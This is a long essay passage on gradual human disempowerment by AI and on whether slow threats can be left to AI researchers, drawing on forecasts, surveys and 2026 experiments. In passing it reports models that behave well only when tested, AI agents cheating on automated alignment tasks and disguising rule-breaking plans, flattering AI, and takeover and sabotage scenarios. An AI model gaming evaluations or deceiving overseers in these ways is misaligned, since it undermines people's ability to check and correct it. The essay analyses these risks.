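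They also disagree about property. People who lose their savings today can usually still work, but pensioners who lose their pensions may have nothing. If everyone lived on investments, everyone would be as vulnerable as a pensioner and depend on the state to enforce their rights. The paper cites England's landowners, who started the industrial revolution rich and well connected but lost power to entrepreneurs. Davidson answers that AI could find the new investments for its owners. That seems right for people who already have capital and are free to invest it. Others could fall far behind, but mostly behind other people, which supports Davidson's claim that the likely result is concentrated power.

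The comparison with kings is weaker. The idea is that humans could keep formal power but gradually become figureheads, as British monarchs did. One reader pointed out that Charles I was executed and Parliament drove out James II. Later kings gave up power peacefully partly because they knew what had happened to earlier kings, so the example resembles a takeover more than a slow decline.

On culture, the authors argue that customers can't use their money to make culture serve their interests if culture determines what they want. They note that anonymous social media accounts run by people with very little money can influence some of the richest people in the world. Davidson replied that people would own the AI that produced culture, and that ideas which badly harm their followers usually lose influence. Clickbait is a fair counterexample, since companies profit from videos that viewers regret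 watching. But wasting an evening is a much smaller harm than giving up control of the government.

The disagreement about competition is easier to state. One defender of the paper described two teams that each use AI to gain power. The first tells its AI to gain as much as possible, while the second adds that humans must stay in charge. The defender expects the first team to win. Greenblatt thinks the second team's AI could compete in the same way, keep its humans safe using few resources, and let them decide how to use the power it gains. If making AI reliable took extra work, he would expect the second team to do most of that work only once.

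A one-time loss is very different from one that recurs every year. In the ownership example, if people lost 30% of their assets at the start but then kept pace, they would still own more than 98% of everything. Their share falls to half only because their assets grow more slowly year after year. Having humans approve every decision would put people at a disadvantage every year, but they could avoid this by setting goals and leaving the rest to AI.

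The defender's best reply is that people would have to keep checking whether the AI was trustworthy, even if it was. Firms that skipped the checks would save money every year. This seems a serious problem because today's models can recognise some tests and behave well only during them.

People who understand the danger could also fail to cooperate. A deal to slow automation would benefit several countries, but they might never agree on how to divide the benefits. Some leaders might accept a century of wealth and power in exchange for letting AI inherit everything afterwards. Davidson thinks a small group whose members deal with each other repeatedly could cooperate better, especially if AI helps them negotiate.

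Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and one of the paper's authors, says his view depends on whether collective problems get easier or harder to solve as everyone gets smarter. He isn't certain whether brilliant AI diplomats, if every town in an arms race had them, would negotiate peace or invent cleverer threats.

Davidson also wrote the strongest version of the threat he could. In it, about 20 leading AI companies sell systems that don't seek power but don't quite serve people's interests. Customers prefer AI that flatters them, so companies stop offering AI that tells unwelcome truths. People increasingly believe that giving AI more control is harmless or even good, and they treat warnings as attacks. He found this more convincing than he had expected, but still thought changes that large were unlikely.

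The objections make it fairly unlikely that every human would lose power to AI that did what its users wanted. They give much less reason to think that people without capital or political office would keep their power. Davidson accepts that competition could take power away from most people without anyone planning a coup. When Forethought estimated the future's value, it counted control by fewer than 20 people as a failure. Someone who agrees can't dismiss gradual disempowerment just because a few humans would stay in charge.

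### How likely is it if alignment succeeds?

Davidson guessed that everyone losing power despite successful alignment was a tenth as likely as extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. Other estimates that look far higher count different outcomes. In an interview with 80,000 Hours recorded in August 2025, Duvenaud gave a 70% to 80% chance that almost everything he values will have been destroyed by 2100. That figure includes sudden takeovers, as well as futures in which AI systems replace people and have interesting lives of their own. If he counted such replacement as good, his estimate would be 5% to 10%.

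The AI researcher Andrew Critch, whom Kulveit and colleagues quote, saw an additional 50% chance that people will gradually give up control to AI in a way that leads to extinction. One LessWrong reader put the combined chance of gradual disempowerment, extreme power concentration and the loss of democracy at about 40%, compared with about 10% for a direct takeover by scheming AI. Neither was estimating what Davidson was judging, so their figures can't show that he was wrong.

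Part of the disagreement is about how well alignment has to work. Gradual disempowerment is most distinct from other threats when AI is aligned enough not to seek power but not enough to look after people's long-term interests. Davidson doubts that this situation would last. Over several years, millions of AIs working as researchers would probably either fix the remaining alignment problems or turn out to be sabotaging the work, and sabotage would be an ordinary takeover threat.

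But companies may not use a solution that works in the laboratory. If a flattering AI sold better than a truthful one, companies could leave the flaw in place. This seems the most plausible way for people to lose influence after researchers have mostly solved alignment, and it is also the one that ordinary consumer law might help prevent.

*Gradual disempowerment*, a short guide from 80,000 Hours, expresses great uncertainty about how likely the various scenarios are. It adds that some versions might not be catastrophic, since people could flourish under benevolent AI or knowingly choose to hand over the future. Davidson similarly thinks it could be a grave mistake not to hand decisions to aligned AI that would make them better than people do. A government that lets AI schedule its trains has probably gained some control over them, as long as ministers can still change the timetable.

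### When would it be too late?

Davidson would leave most work on gradual disempowerment until later. By the time an AI takeover or a coup is obvious, it may be too late to stop. In a gradual process, people would have years to study what was happening and powerful AI to help them respond. Robin Hanson also argues for waiting, and Davidson adds that AI could help with the research.

But people would lose different kinds of influence at different times, and some would be much harder to recover than others.

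| What AI has replaced | What people have lost | How they might recover it |
|---|---|---|
| Staff in a firm or ministry | The skills to do the work without AI | Train new staff over several years |
| Most paid work | Wages, the power to strike and much of their importance as taxpayers | Vote for new taxes and incomes, if elections still decide policy |
| Officials, police and soldiers | The chance that people inside the state will refuse an order | Perhaps no peaceful way |

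Whether governments or private firms automate first affects how long people have to prevent gradual disempowerment. If governments automate their police and armies first, disempowerment could become irreversible while most people still have jobs. Voters may have decades to respond if private firms automate first and the state still needs people. Employment figures alone would therefore be a poor guide to how much time is left.

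Critch expected people to give up control sooner than most forecasts of a slow threat suggest. He placed 80% of his estimated risk between 2030 and 2040, with the last people dying between 2040 and 2050. On that view, people could lose control up to 20 years before the last deaths.

*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) puts the deadline for passing a tax that protects the public before governments lose their reasons to look after citizens. After that, a government living on revenue from AI might see little need for one. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a scenario in which governments rush to rescue whichever industry is visibly collapsing, and nobody deals with people's slower loss of influence. Over thirty years, elections continue but come to mean very little. The scenario isn't a forecast, but governments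 do often put off problems that aren't yet urgent.

Duvenaud thinks people need better forecasting, government and ways to cooperate before they lose power in practice. He expects gradual disempowerment to go some way before a coup or a misaligned AI quickly finishes the process. If so, work on the slow threat has the same deadline as work on the sudden one. Work that keeps people involved in armies and ministries would also make a sudden takeover harder.

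There are also reasons to expect a later deadline. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that disempowerment is permanent only if people have lost every realistic way to regain their influence. A country that relies heavily on AI isn't permanently disempowered if its parliament can still order companies to switch systems off and people will enforce the order. Switching them off might cause a recession, but voters sometimes accept one to avoid something worse.

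The value of working on gradual disempowerment now depends heavily on when it would become irreversible. Suppose it is a tenth as likely as a takeover, but just as bad and just as easy to work on. If it becomes irreversible in five years, the earlier projections suggest that it will receive only about an eighth or a ninth as much work as takeover. With logarithmic returns, an extra year of work on it would then be worth roughly 75% to 90% as much as a year on takeover. If it becomes irreversible in 25 years, the figure falls to 6% at most. So whether to wait depends as much on Davidson's confidence that people will have time to respond as on his low estimate of its probability.

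### What the evidence from 2026 shows

Figures on how many organisations use AI don't measure how many depend on it, and people can depend on AI without losing control. A bank depends on AI if losing it would stop loan approvals for a week. People have lost control of the bank's lending only if nobody, including its owners and regulators, could change how it lends.

Some of the clearest evidence of dependence comes from AI companies. In the poll that Tadepalli discussed, the median OpenAI researcher would give up 40% of their team to keep their AI models. This measures dependence better than a count of users would, because it shows what people would sacrifice.

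METR's estimates also suggest that if Anthropic stopped using AI, its pace of progress would fall from about twice its historical rate to about 1.2 times that rate. The company could still operate, but a rival that kept using AI would advance about 1.7 times as fast. This fits the claim that competition makes it hard to give up AI even when people still know how to work without it. It doesn't show that Anthropic's managers have lost control of the company, and few other businesses are likely to rely on AI as much.

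It also matters whether people still make their own judgements when they use AI. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, distinguishes following an assistant's advice from being disempowered by it. The study also predicts that people working with AI will outcompete people working alone before AI replaces either group. If work done with AI fits people's values less well, culture and the economy could get worse while employment stays high.

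Evidence about governments would be more important, since they control police and armies. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that people may not notice small losses of control over military AI until they have already ceded authority. It calls for a formal definition of gradual disempowerment as a first step towards detecting it. Counting the ministries that use AI wouldn't be enough, because a ministry that drafts half its letters with AI may be less worrying than an army that uses AI only to decide whom to attack.

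In the interview, Duvenaud compared people to a turkey that a farmer feeds every day. Each meal seems to show that the farmer cares about the turkey, but the farmer is fattening it up to eat it. Cheaper goods and better services could look equally reassuring whether people were keeping control or losing it. The evidence from 2026 supports the first part of the theory, that organisations come to rely on AI and find it hard to stop. The claim that people then lose the ability to govern those organisations still rests mostly on argument.

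### Is there useful work to do now?

One LessWrong reader doubted that an early start would help. The reader imagined a small group in 1990 that foresaw fake news and the weakening of democracy around 2020, and questioned whether even $100 million a year would have let it fix problems that the whole world couldn't fix once they arrived. The reader also asked how to divide work between gradual disempowerment and a sudden takeover. Duvenaud replied that work on takeover was still underfunded and that gradual disempowerment was "much less shovel-ready as a discipline". He also expected AI systems that served particular people to eventually start working on the problem for them. Duvenaud is one of the main people warning about gradual disempowerment, so his assessment is good evidence that the field couldn't yet make use of thousands of new people.

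The group in 1990 probably couldn't have designed good rules for social media, but it could still have begun measuring public trust or influenced early internet law. In 1996 the United States passed a law that protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post, and social media companies still rely on it. But the group would have needed luck to know which law would matter.

80,000 Hours also recommends researching the problem before working on specific solutions. Its guide lists four reasons to doubt that the problem is pressing: advanced AI may solve it, the damage may fall short of an existential catastrophe, there may be no good solutions, or people may not mind the outcome. Research on each of these doubts could be useful now. For example, if nobody can describe a solution that might work even with full government support, people should probably work on something else.

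Kulveit and colleagues don't have a full plan either, but they suggest requiring human oversight of important decisions, taxing AI revenue, and giving people AI delegates to represent their interests. They expect limits on AI's influence to be mostly stopgaps, because companies have reason to avoid any limit that costs money and other countries have reason not to copy it.

Better measurement is a more modest aim. The paper proposes tracking the share of GDP that goes to AI, the share of major company decisions that AI makes, and how much money AI spends unsupervised. *Tracking AI Influence*, a small public website, already gathers such indicators. Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that Kulveit, Deger Turan of the forecasting site Metaculus and others were developing a Gradual Disempowerment Index. They want to turn vague claims about human influence into questions that forecasters can answer.

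Duvenaud acknowledges that such measures are hard to interpret. A fall in sexually transmitted disease could mean that people had become too isolated to meet, or that medicine had improved. The share of GDP going to humans seems a better measure, but human-AI hybrids might one day claim to count as human. Yearly drills without AI would avoid some of this ambiguity, because their results would mean much the same in 2035 as they would now.

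Duvenaud's most testable project is to train a language model only on text written up to, say, 1930 and ask it to predict newspaper headlines from 1940. Researchers can compare the predictions with what happened and improve the method. They can then apply it to a present-day model to forecast 2035 and how different policies might change the future.

Later text can slip into the project's training data, as when a document supposedly from the 1930s mentions genetic engineering, and society may now be changing too fast for lessons from the past to apply. But the project lets researchers find out when they are wrong, which little other work on gradual disempowerment does.

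Duvenaud also wants better tools for cooperation, such as ways for rival countries to check that each other's AI will keep an agreement. These could help with nearly every threat from AI, so others already have reasons to build them. They could also make it easier for AI systems to cooperate without people. He generally favours developing them faster but isn't sure of the overall effect. He thinks institutional reform in general is less neglected than it looks, since nobody opposes better institutions, but that designing institutions for a world in which AI can do almost all the work is neglected.

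Duvenaud also advises Workshop Labs, which plans to let people train AI on their own knowledge and keep the money it earns. This might preserve their bargaining power for a few years, but Duvenaud acknowledges that it could also speed up their replacement.

### What can wait

The two sides disagree about how much danger would remain once AI systems were aligned, but they agree more than it seems about which work to do early.

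| Work | If Davidson and Greenblatt are right | If Kulveit and colleagues are right |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping people able to refuse orders in police forces and armies | Can't wait, because automation would make coups easier | Can't wait, because people may never recover this power |
| Making sure that people can use truthful AI | Can't wait, because their argument depends on it | Can't wait, but won't be enough |
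| Recording how far institutions depend on AI | Worth a small effort now, in case they are wrong | Can't wait, because nobody can measure 2026 later |
| Taxes on AI and new sources of income | Can wait until wages begin to fall | The power to tax can't wait, but the rates can |
| Rules about culture that AI produces | Can wait | Can mostly wait, because nobody knows which rules would help |
| Theory of how to keep whole institutions serving people | Can wait for AI researchers | Should start now, because it may take many steps |

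Davidson and Greenblatt's case for waiting assumes that leaders and shareholders can ask AI about their own interests and get honest answers. If AI companies or governments controlled those answers first, waiting would no longer be safe, even if the case's other assumptions held. So people who find the case convincing should still want early rules against AI that secretly favours its maker or the government.

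Even if Kulveit and colleagues are right about everything, some kinds of early work aren't worthwhile. Detailed taxes designed now could soon be out of date, and rules about AI-made culture could give governments the kind of power over citizens that the paper warns about. Both are better left until people can see how AI has changed work and the media.

Theory is the hardest to judge. Kulveit and colleagues want research into "ecosystem alignment", or how to keep a whole society of people and AI systems working in people's interests. Davidson would expect AI to make most of that progress later. But *Gradual Disempowerment Shell Games and Flinches*, Kulveit's follow-up essay, gives a reason to be cautious about waiting. It describes how economists assume that governments will deal with the problem, while experts on government assume that culture or the economy will, so each relies on the field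 they know least about. Leaving the theory to future AI systems could be the same habit. A few dozen people from different fields could check now whether each field's solution depends on another field having already solved the problem.

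## Can slow threats be left to AI researchers?

Someone who takes gradual disempowerment seriously may still want to leave it alone for now, because AI could soon be much better than people at working out what to do about it. The same argument applies to any slow threat. If superintelligent AI is misaligned, it will take over, and the slow threats will never matter. If it is aligned, people can ask it to solve them. Either way, people should work on alignment now and leave the rest until later.

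MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, accept this argument for some problems but reject it as a general rule. They think searching for new drugs by hand can wait, for example. If AI can find most useful drugs in 2030, a chemist who finds one in 2028 helps patients two years sooner but makes almost no difference after that. They also see limited value in preparing now for nanotechnology, or for technology that can change what people want, because both will probably come late in a period of rapid progress. They would still like a few people to become experts in these technologies, since they could affect other problems.

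The argument leaves out a third possibility, that AI never seizes power but doesn't quite serve people's long-term interests either, as in Davidson's story about companies that sell flattering AI. Slow threats would then matter a great deal, and people couldn't rely on AI to solve them.

### Threats that arrive before the help

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years, but not to speed everything up equally. Mathematics and computer science would move fastest, and research that needs slow or expensive experiments would lag behind. People would think, learn and negotiate at about the same speed as now. To illustrate this, they imagine the century after 1925 squeezed into a decade. The Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have decided in 20 minutes how to answer the Soviet ultimatum.

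Even an aligned superintelligence would come too late to solve some problems. A small group could use AI of intermediate ability to take complete control of a country. The group would then also control the more powerful AI that came later, so nobody else could use that AI to restore the balance of power. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this danger would come before an AI takeover, because AI can more easily seize power for people who want it and already have some than for itself. AI might also damage public debate before any AI was good enough to advise on protecting it. That would make slow threats harder to deal with, since voters and politicians have to recognise them first.

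People can sometimes postpone a problem until AI can help with it. For example, countries could agree not to send probes to settle other star systems until they had used superintelligence to think about how to govern those star systems. A country worried about gradual disempowerment could put off automating its police until it had AI it trusted to advise on the risks. But it would have to make the decision to wait before it had that advice.

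### Opportunities that close early

The best chance to deal with a problem may come before the problem arrives. Countries are now setting norms and laws for autonomous weapons, which could affect how large their drone armies eventually become. MacAskill and Moorhouse also expected major agreements on the use of outer space by around 2027. The last significant one has lasted nearly 60 years almost unchanged, so AI that arrives in 2030 may have to work within whatever countries sign before then.

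Other opportunities close because people and institutions take years to change. Countries can spend years negotiating a treaty, even with clever AI assistants. Politicians and chief executives usually stay in their posts for years too, so the people who will decide how to use superintelligence may already hold office when it arrives. Ord's serial depth applies to them as well, because if they haven't learned the background by then, events may move too fast for them to catch up.

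Some bargains are possible only while nobody knows who will win. Suppose one country has a 20% chance of reaching superintelligence first, its rival has an 80% chance, and the winner would gain complete control. The two countries could agree in advance to divide power 20 to 80. If each values power in proportion to the square root of its share, both would gain from the agreement.

| Country | Value of taking its chances | Value of the agreement |
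|---|---|---|
| 20% chance of winning | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| 80% chance of winning | 0.80 | 0.89 |

Once the favourite has won, it can keep everything, worth 1, or share and keep 0.89. At that point, even excellent AI advice couldn't give it a selfish reason to sign an agreement to share. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that countries would find it very hard to make promises to share credible, since the winner could break them.

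Something similar could happen within a country. Today almost all Americans might support rules that stop one person or a small group from taking complete control of the government. As it becomes clearer who could gain that much power from AI, those people will have more reason to oppose the rules and more money to do it with.

### Getting help sooner and to more people

Researchers can also do work now that makes AI useful sooner, such as collecting data that a future AI will need or writing down exactly what they want it to find out. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that gaining even a few months could be enormously useful during an intelligence explosion, because AI would do so much work in that time. AI might also then be able to help before the problem arises.

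Decision-makers have to be able and willing to use the AI. When MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote, British and American civil servants working on sensitive matters couldn't easily use the best models available to the public. Governments can change their purchasing rules and train their staff before AI advice becomes crucial. Willingness may be harder to change. Officials could already listen to more impartial experts, but they often choose advisers for their loyalty, ideology or personal connections, and they may choose AI systems the same way.

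It also matters what advice AI gives and who receives it. A flattering AI would confirm what a minister already believed, and an AI that only a few company leaders could use would make those leaders more powerful. Developers are already setting standards for how their AI should behave, and MacAskill and Moorhouse think some of these standards could carry over to superintelligence.

This conflicts less than it seems to with MacAskill's more recent advice that large donors save most of their money for the intelligence explosion. Donors can save money for later, unlike a chance to influence a treaty.

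### How much research AI can do in 2026

AI already does a lot of research at the companies that build it. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development the month before, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings from Anthropic's own models, so it may not be very accurate. MacAskill and Moorhouse had suggested that people agree in advance on a sign that the intelligence explosion has begun, such as AI doing half the labour of machine-learning researchers. That sign could come fairly soon, although leading a quarter of the work isn't the same as doing a quarter of the labour.

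Leaving alignment research to AI requires a different milestone. Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* focuses on AI that can safely do this research at least as well as the best human experts. With such AI, people could expect to do at least as well as they would with human researchers alone, and much faster.

AI may already be close to that level on problems with a clear score. Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers* describes an experiment in which nine AI researchers looked for better ways to train a model without correct labels. A score of 1 meant the model did as well as one trained on the correct labels. The AI researchers reached 0.97 after 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000.

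Chen and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 a wider range of problems. They chose ten known failures of AI models, including deception, flattery and obeying disguised harmful requests. For each failure, five agents worked for up to 48 hours, testing training methods on small models and sharing their results. The agents never saw the test questions. A method scored zero unless it improved the model on every test, and the researchers rejected methods that made the model significantly worse at general tasks. For all ten failures, the leading method also worked on a test the agents didn't know about.

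The researchers also collected ideas from 28 people with experience in AI safety, who had up to eight hours each. Their ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and the best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that on deception, AI closed 85% of the gap between the model's original behaviour and perfect behaviour, while the human ideas closed 20%. The comparison favours AI, because the people couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the AI result was the best of about 150 attempts. At about $4 an hour each, five agents running for the full 48 hours would cost about $960, plus the chips used for training, while one person's eight hours cost $1,200.

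Chen and colleagues also had AI train a more capable model. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours training an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which had received little of Anthropic's usual alignment training. The early version's score in simulated audits rose to 65%, while the released version scored 72%. The audits covered only the ten failures, so the result doesn't show that AI could do all the alignment work for a new model.

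*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well AI chooses experiments, using eight open-ended problems in AI research. Each model designed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent ran the experiments for every model. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts and compared how much computing power each model needed to match the best human attempt. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, with a plausible range of 1.15 to 4.37, and cost about a thirtieth as much per attempt.

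By this measure, the best models have doubled in efficiency about every three months since December 2025, but judged by their final scores, they have taken 14.6 months to double. The gap may be because extra experiments bring diminishing gains, so a slightly better researcher can match an expert's result with far less computing. The three-month figure may be more useful for predicting how quickly AI will take over research that people can already do, and the 14.6-month figure for predicting when AI will solve problems that people have failed to solve.

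In all these experiments, people chose the problem. AI seems much worse at judging which research is worth doing. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose the better of two AI safety research proposals and compared their answers with experienced researchers' judgements. The researchers rated the proposals alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their ratings. Before the discussions, they agreed only 53% of the time. Baig and colleagues kept only the judgements that the researchers felt strongly about after the discussions, and only the pairs of proposals whose ratings differed by at least two points on a five-point scale. This raised agreement to an estimated 77% and left 92 pairs.

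Baig and colleagues found that the best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 55 of these 92 pairs (60%), but only when it used the most effort. It scored 48% when it used little. Even 60% is weak evidence of skill, because someone guessing would do at least that well about 4% of the time, and if ten models all guessed, the best of them would do so about a third of the time. When Sarah Wang repeated the test with newer models in November, two scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

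The test is too small to rank the models, and readers in a LessWrong discussion of *TASTE* objected that both the people and the models had too little time. But the results provide no evidence that AI has improved as quickly at judging research as at doing it.

### Why slow threats are harder to hand over

Much of the work on slow threats is more like judging proposals than improving a test score. Chen and colleagues point out that their AI researchers would have nothing to improve without a test. A single test may not be enough, because the methods they developed for only one test didn't carry over to others.

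Suppose a government asks AI to increase the share of important decisions that people approve. The AI could do this by having an official sign every decision without reading it, which would raise the score without giving people any more influence. Models already make this kind of mistake. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, a set of case studies from the research group Arcadia Impact, found that models working towards a score often misunderstood the spirit of an alignment task and also sometimes cheated openly.

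Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts by AI agents. In most of these, an agent resubmitted the same method to try for a higher score by chance, but some agents tried to disguise plans that broke the rules. The team could recognise cheating because they had set clear rules and could read the agents' reasoning. Someone who asks AI how to keep a parliament powerful for 50 years would find it much harder to tell a good answer from one that only looks good.

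AI can also get safety research wrong without cheating. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI could produce convincing safety research with serious errors that neither people nor other AI systems notice. People would then trust an unsafe system. This could happen even if the AI had no hidden goals and the safety problem had a solution.

Asking more AI systems to check the work may not help much, because systems with the same training tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose ten reviewers each have a 20% chance of missing a fatal flaw in a plan. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about one in ten million. If they are copies of the same AI and always miss the same things, the chance is still 20%. People may not notice the flaw either. At Arcadia Impact, each automated project produced a couple of hundred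 batches of jargon-filled changes, and researchers who looked through them often got the wrong impression.

Human researchers make undetected errors too, as Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge, and nobody has a reliable way to check human proposals about gradual disempowerment. So AI should be compared with fallible people. AI might still do more harm if many governments relied on a few similar systems, because those governments could all make the same mistake at once.

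AI systems could earn some trust by making predictions that people can check. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that a system with a good record on such predictions might also deserve trust on related questions that are harder to verify. Duvenaud's project, which asks a model trained on old text to predict later headlines, is one way to build such a record for slow social change. But a good forecaster may still give bad advice about what to do, and nobody knows how far skill at checkable research carries over to research that is hard to check. A participant in the discussion of *TASTE* doubted that training AI to do well on one hard-to-check benchmark improves its other abilities much, since models would probably be much stronger by now if it did.

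For now, AI can take over measurable tasks and give people more time for other work. In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, frmsaul (2026) expects that human researchers will still decide which measures matter, interpret surprising results and work out how a disaster could happen. For most slow threats, people haven't yet done enough of this work for AI to have many measurable tasks to take over.

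### Starting research that AI can finish

It may be worth starting research that people have no hope of finishing in time. *Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research*, a 2025 LessWrong post, argues that AI could continue unfinished research, and that people could direct the AI better if they had already clarified the main questions. Otherwise they would have to rely more on AI's judgement about what to study. The post is mainly about theories of how agents behave and make decisions, which might take people decades to turn into practical methods. A theory of how to keep whole institutions serving people could take just as long.

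Some readers were unconvinced. One thought short timelines still make such research about ten times less useful, because researchers could spend that time making current AI safer. That reader also worried that a flawed theory would lead AI in the wrong direction.

Other readers disagreed about whether AI would ever take up work on slow threats. One expected AI companies to decide what their AI researchers study, and concluded that anyone starting a long project should first convince those companies of its value. Another replied that outsiders could buy access to models almost as good as the companies' own and do the research themselves. This may not help much if the companies keep most of the computing power for their own projects, as the first reader expected.

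The experiments by Chen and colleagues provide some evidence about whether AI agents benefit from starting with human work. Agents that began with a researcher's idea did no better than those that chose their own. But without their survey of existing research, the agents closed about 21% of the gap on flattery instead of 29%. Each figure comes from a single run, so the difference could be chance. The agents also followed existing research closely, and 98% of their methods against flattery built on the same published approach.

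If AI treats slow threats the same way, a body of careful research could be more useful to it than one clever proposal. Recording which ideas failed and why would also help keep AI from following one of them because it is popular. There is so little research on gradual disempowerment that a few dozen people could noticeably change what AI learns from it.

People planning to hand over their work to AI should also change the order in which they do it. One reader suggested leaving projects that need a lot of engineering until AI reduces the work involved. Another gave the example of research on ageing, where scientists need years to collect data on slow changes. The more data they collect now, the easier it will be for AI to continue the work.

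### What must be true before people rely on AI's judgement

People can use AI for research without trusting it on everything, but at some point they may have to act on advice they can't check. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* considers the extreme case, in which AI does nearly all the work of managing AI risks, including the strategy. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, thinks this could be safe only if the AI meets several conditions:

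- It isn't *scheming*, which means secretly working against the people it is supposed to serve.
- It does its best, and does well, on messy open-ended work that nobody can check.
- It shows good judgement on questions where it gets little or no feedback.
- It remains under the direction of a human group or institution, which keeps the long-term decisions about values, such as how to govern the Earth.

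The first AI that people rely on wouldn't need to be perfect. Redwood Research hopes it could be good enough to make later systems wiser and better aligned, which would then do the same for their successors. Redwood calls the range of starting points that would lead to this the "Basin of Good Deference". It is pretty confident that something like this basin exists, but less sure how hard it would be to reach.

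The AI would also need enough time to do this before outside dangers, such as a rival's AI, became too serious. Redwood Research guesses that, with a good start and a lead of about a month, AI would have a better than 90% chance of managing the risks. But Redwood thinks relying on AI in a rush is hugely risky, and would much rather have more time to prepare.

Slow threats may allow people to rely on AI for some tasks and not others, for instance by letting it search for policies while they choose the overall strategy. But Redwood Research expects such arrangements to become harder to maintain, because organisations that refuse to hand over decisions will struggle to compete. Kulveit and colleagues describe this same pressure as a cause of gradual disempowerment. Anyone who plans to have AI solve gradual disempowerment therefore has to keep people able to take decisions back while they hand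 over more of them.

In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, Bentham's Bulldog (2026), a blogger who was visiting Forethought, would welcome a future in which AI makes most of the important decisions. Bentham's Bulldog thinks AI could be wiser, kinder and faster than people, and is wary of many efforts to prevent gradual disempowerment because they might also prevent a good transfer of power. But the AI would first need to show strong evidence of alignment, be good at philosophy, have consistent preferences, be intelligent enough and be open to changing its values for good reasons. It should also do well at smaller decisions, such as running a company, and then advise people on big ones for a while before making them alone.

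The two sets of conditions overlap, but they could lead to very different futures. Redwood Research wants AI to leave the final choice of values to people, while Bentham's Bulldog wants AI to be able to reach moral conclusions that most people reject.

Both require good judgement on questions whose answers can't be checked, and the evidence from 2026 doesn't show that AI has it. Models do poorly on TASTE, and Lindsey reports that alignment training often carries over poorly to new situations. People have good reason to use AI for research they can check, but not yet to let it decide how to deal with a slow threat.

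### Will trustworthy help come in time?

People can safely leave a slow threat to AI only if its point of no return comes after trustworthy help is available and they have used it. That means the point of no return must be later than

date when AI can do the work + time to establish whether to trust it + time for decision-makers to start using it + time to carry out the solution

Suppose AI can do the work at the start of 2028. Researchers need a year to establish that they can trust it, ministers take another year to start using it, and the resulting law takes three years to pass and put into practice. The solution is in place at the start of 2033, seven years early for a threat that becomes irreversible in 2040 but two years late for one that becomes irreversible in 2031. If ministers already had secure access to AI and the legal powers to act on its advice, the last two steps might take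 one year instead of four. The solution would then be ready in 2030, before either threat becomes irreversible.

Each step could also fail. If each of the four has a 90% chance of success, given that the earlier ones succeeded, the whole plan has about a 66% chance. The earlier example of a threat with a 30% chance of being real assumed that early action was certain to work. Waiting then made sense only if a late response was more than two-thirds likely to work, even if it required no resources, and relying on AI would fall just short of that. But if early action would work only half the time, a late response needs just a 17% chance. Nobody has a convincing remedy for gradual disempowerment, which is a good reason to leave the full solution to AI and do the less demanding work now that makes the later steps possible.

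The same test gives different answers for different problems.

| Problem | Will trustworthy help come first? | What people need to do before it comes |
|---|---|---|
| Dangers from nanotechnology | Probably | Have a few people learn the subject |
| Control of other star systems | Yes, if countries agree to wait | Negotiate the agreement |
| First rules for autonomous weapons | No, because countries are setting them now | Influence the rules |
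| Automated police and armies | Unclear | Delay automation, or keep enough people to reverse it |
| AI advice that secretly favours its maker | No, because it would make the help itself untrustworthy | Set standards and check that developers follow them |

Faster progress in AI doesn't necessarily make it safer to wait. If trustworthy AI help comes two years sooner, but firms and ministries also hand over their decisions two years sooner, people have no more time to use it than before. They gain time only if the help speeds up more than the threat does. That is likely for climate change, which doesn't depend on AI to get worse. It is much less certain for gradual disempowerment, because companies can start replacing their staff with AI before anyone knows whether to trust its judgement.
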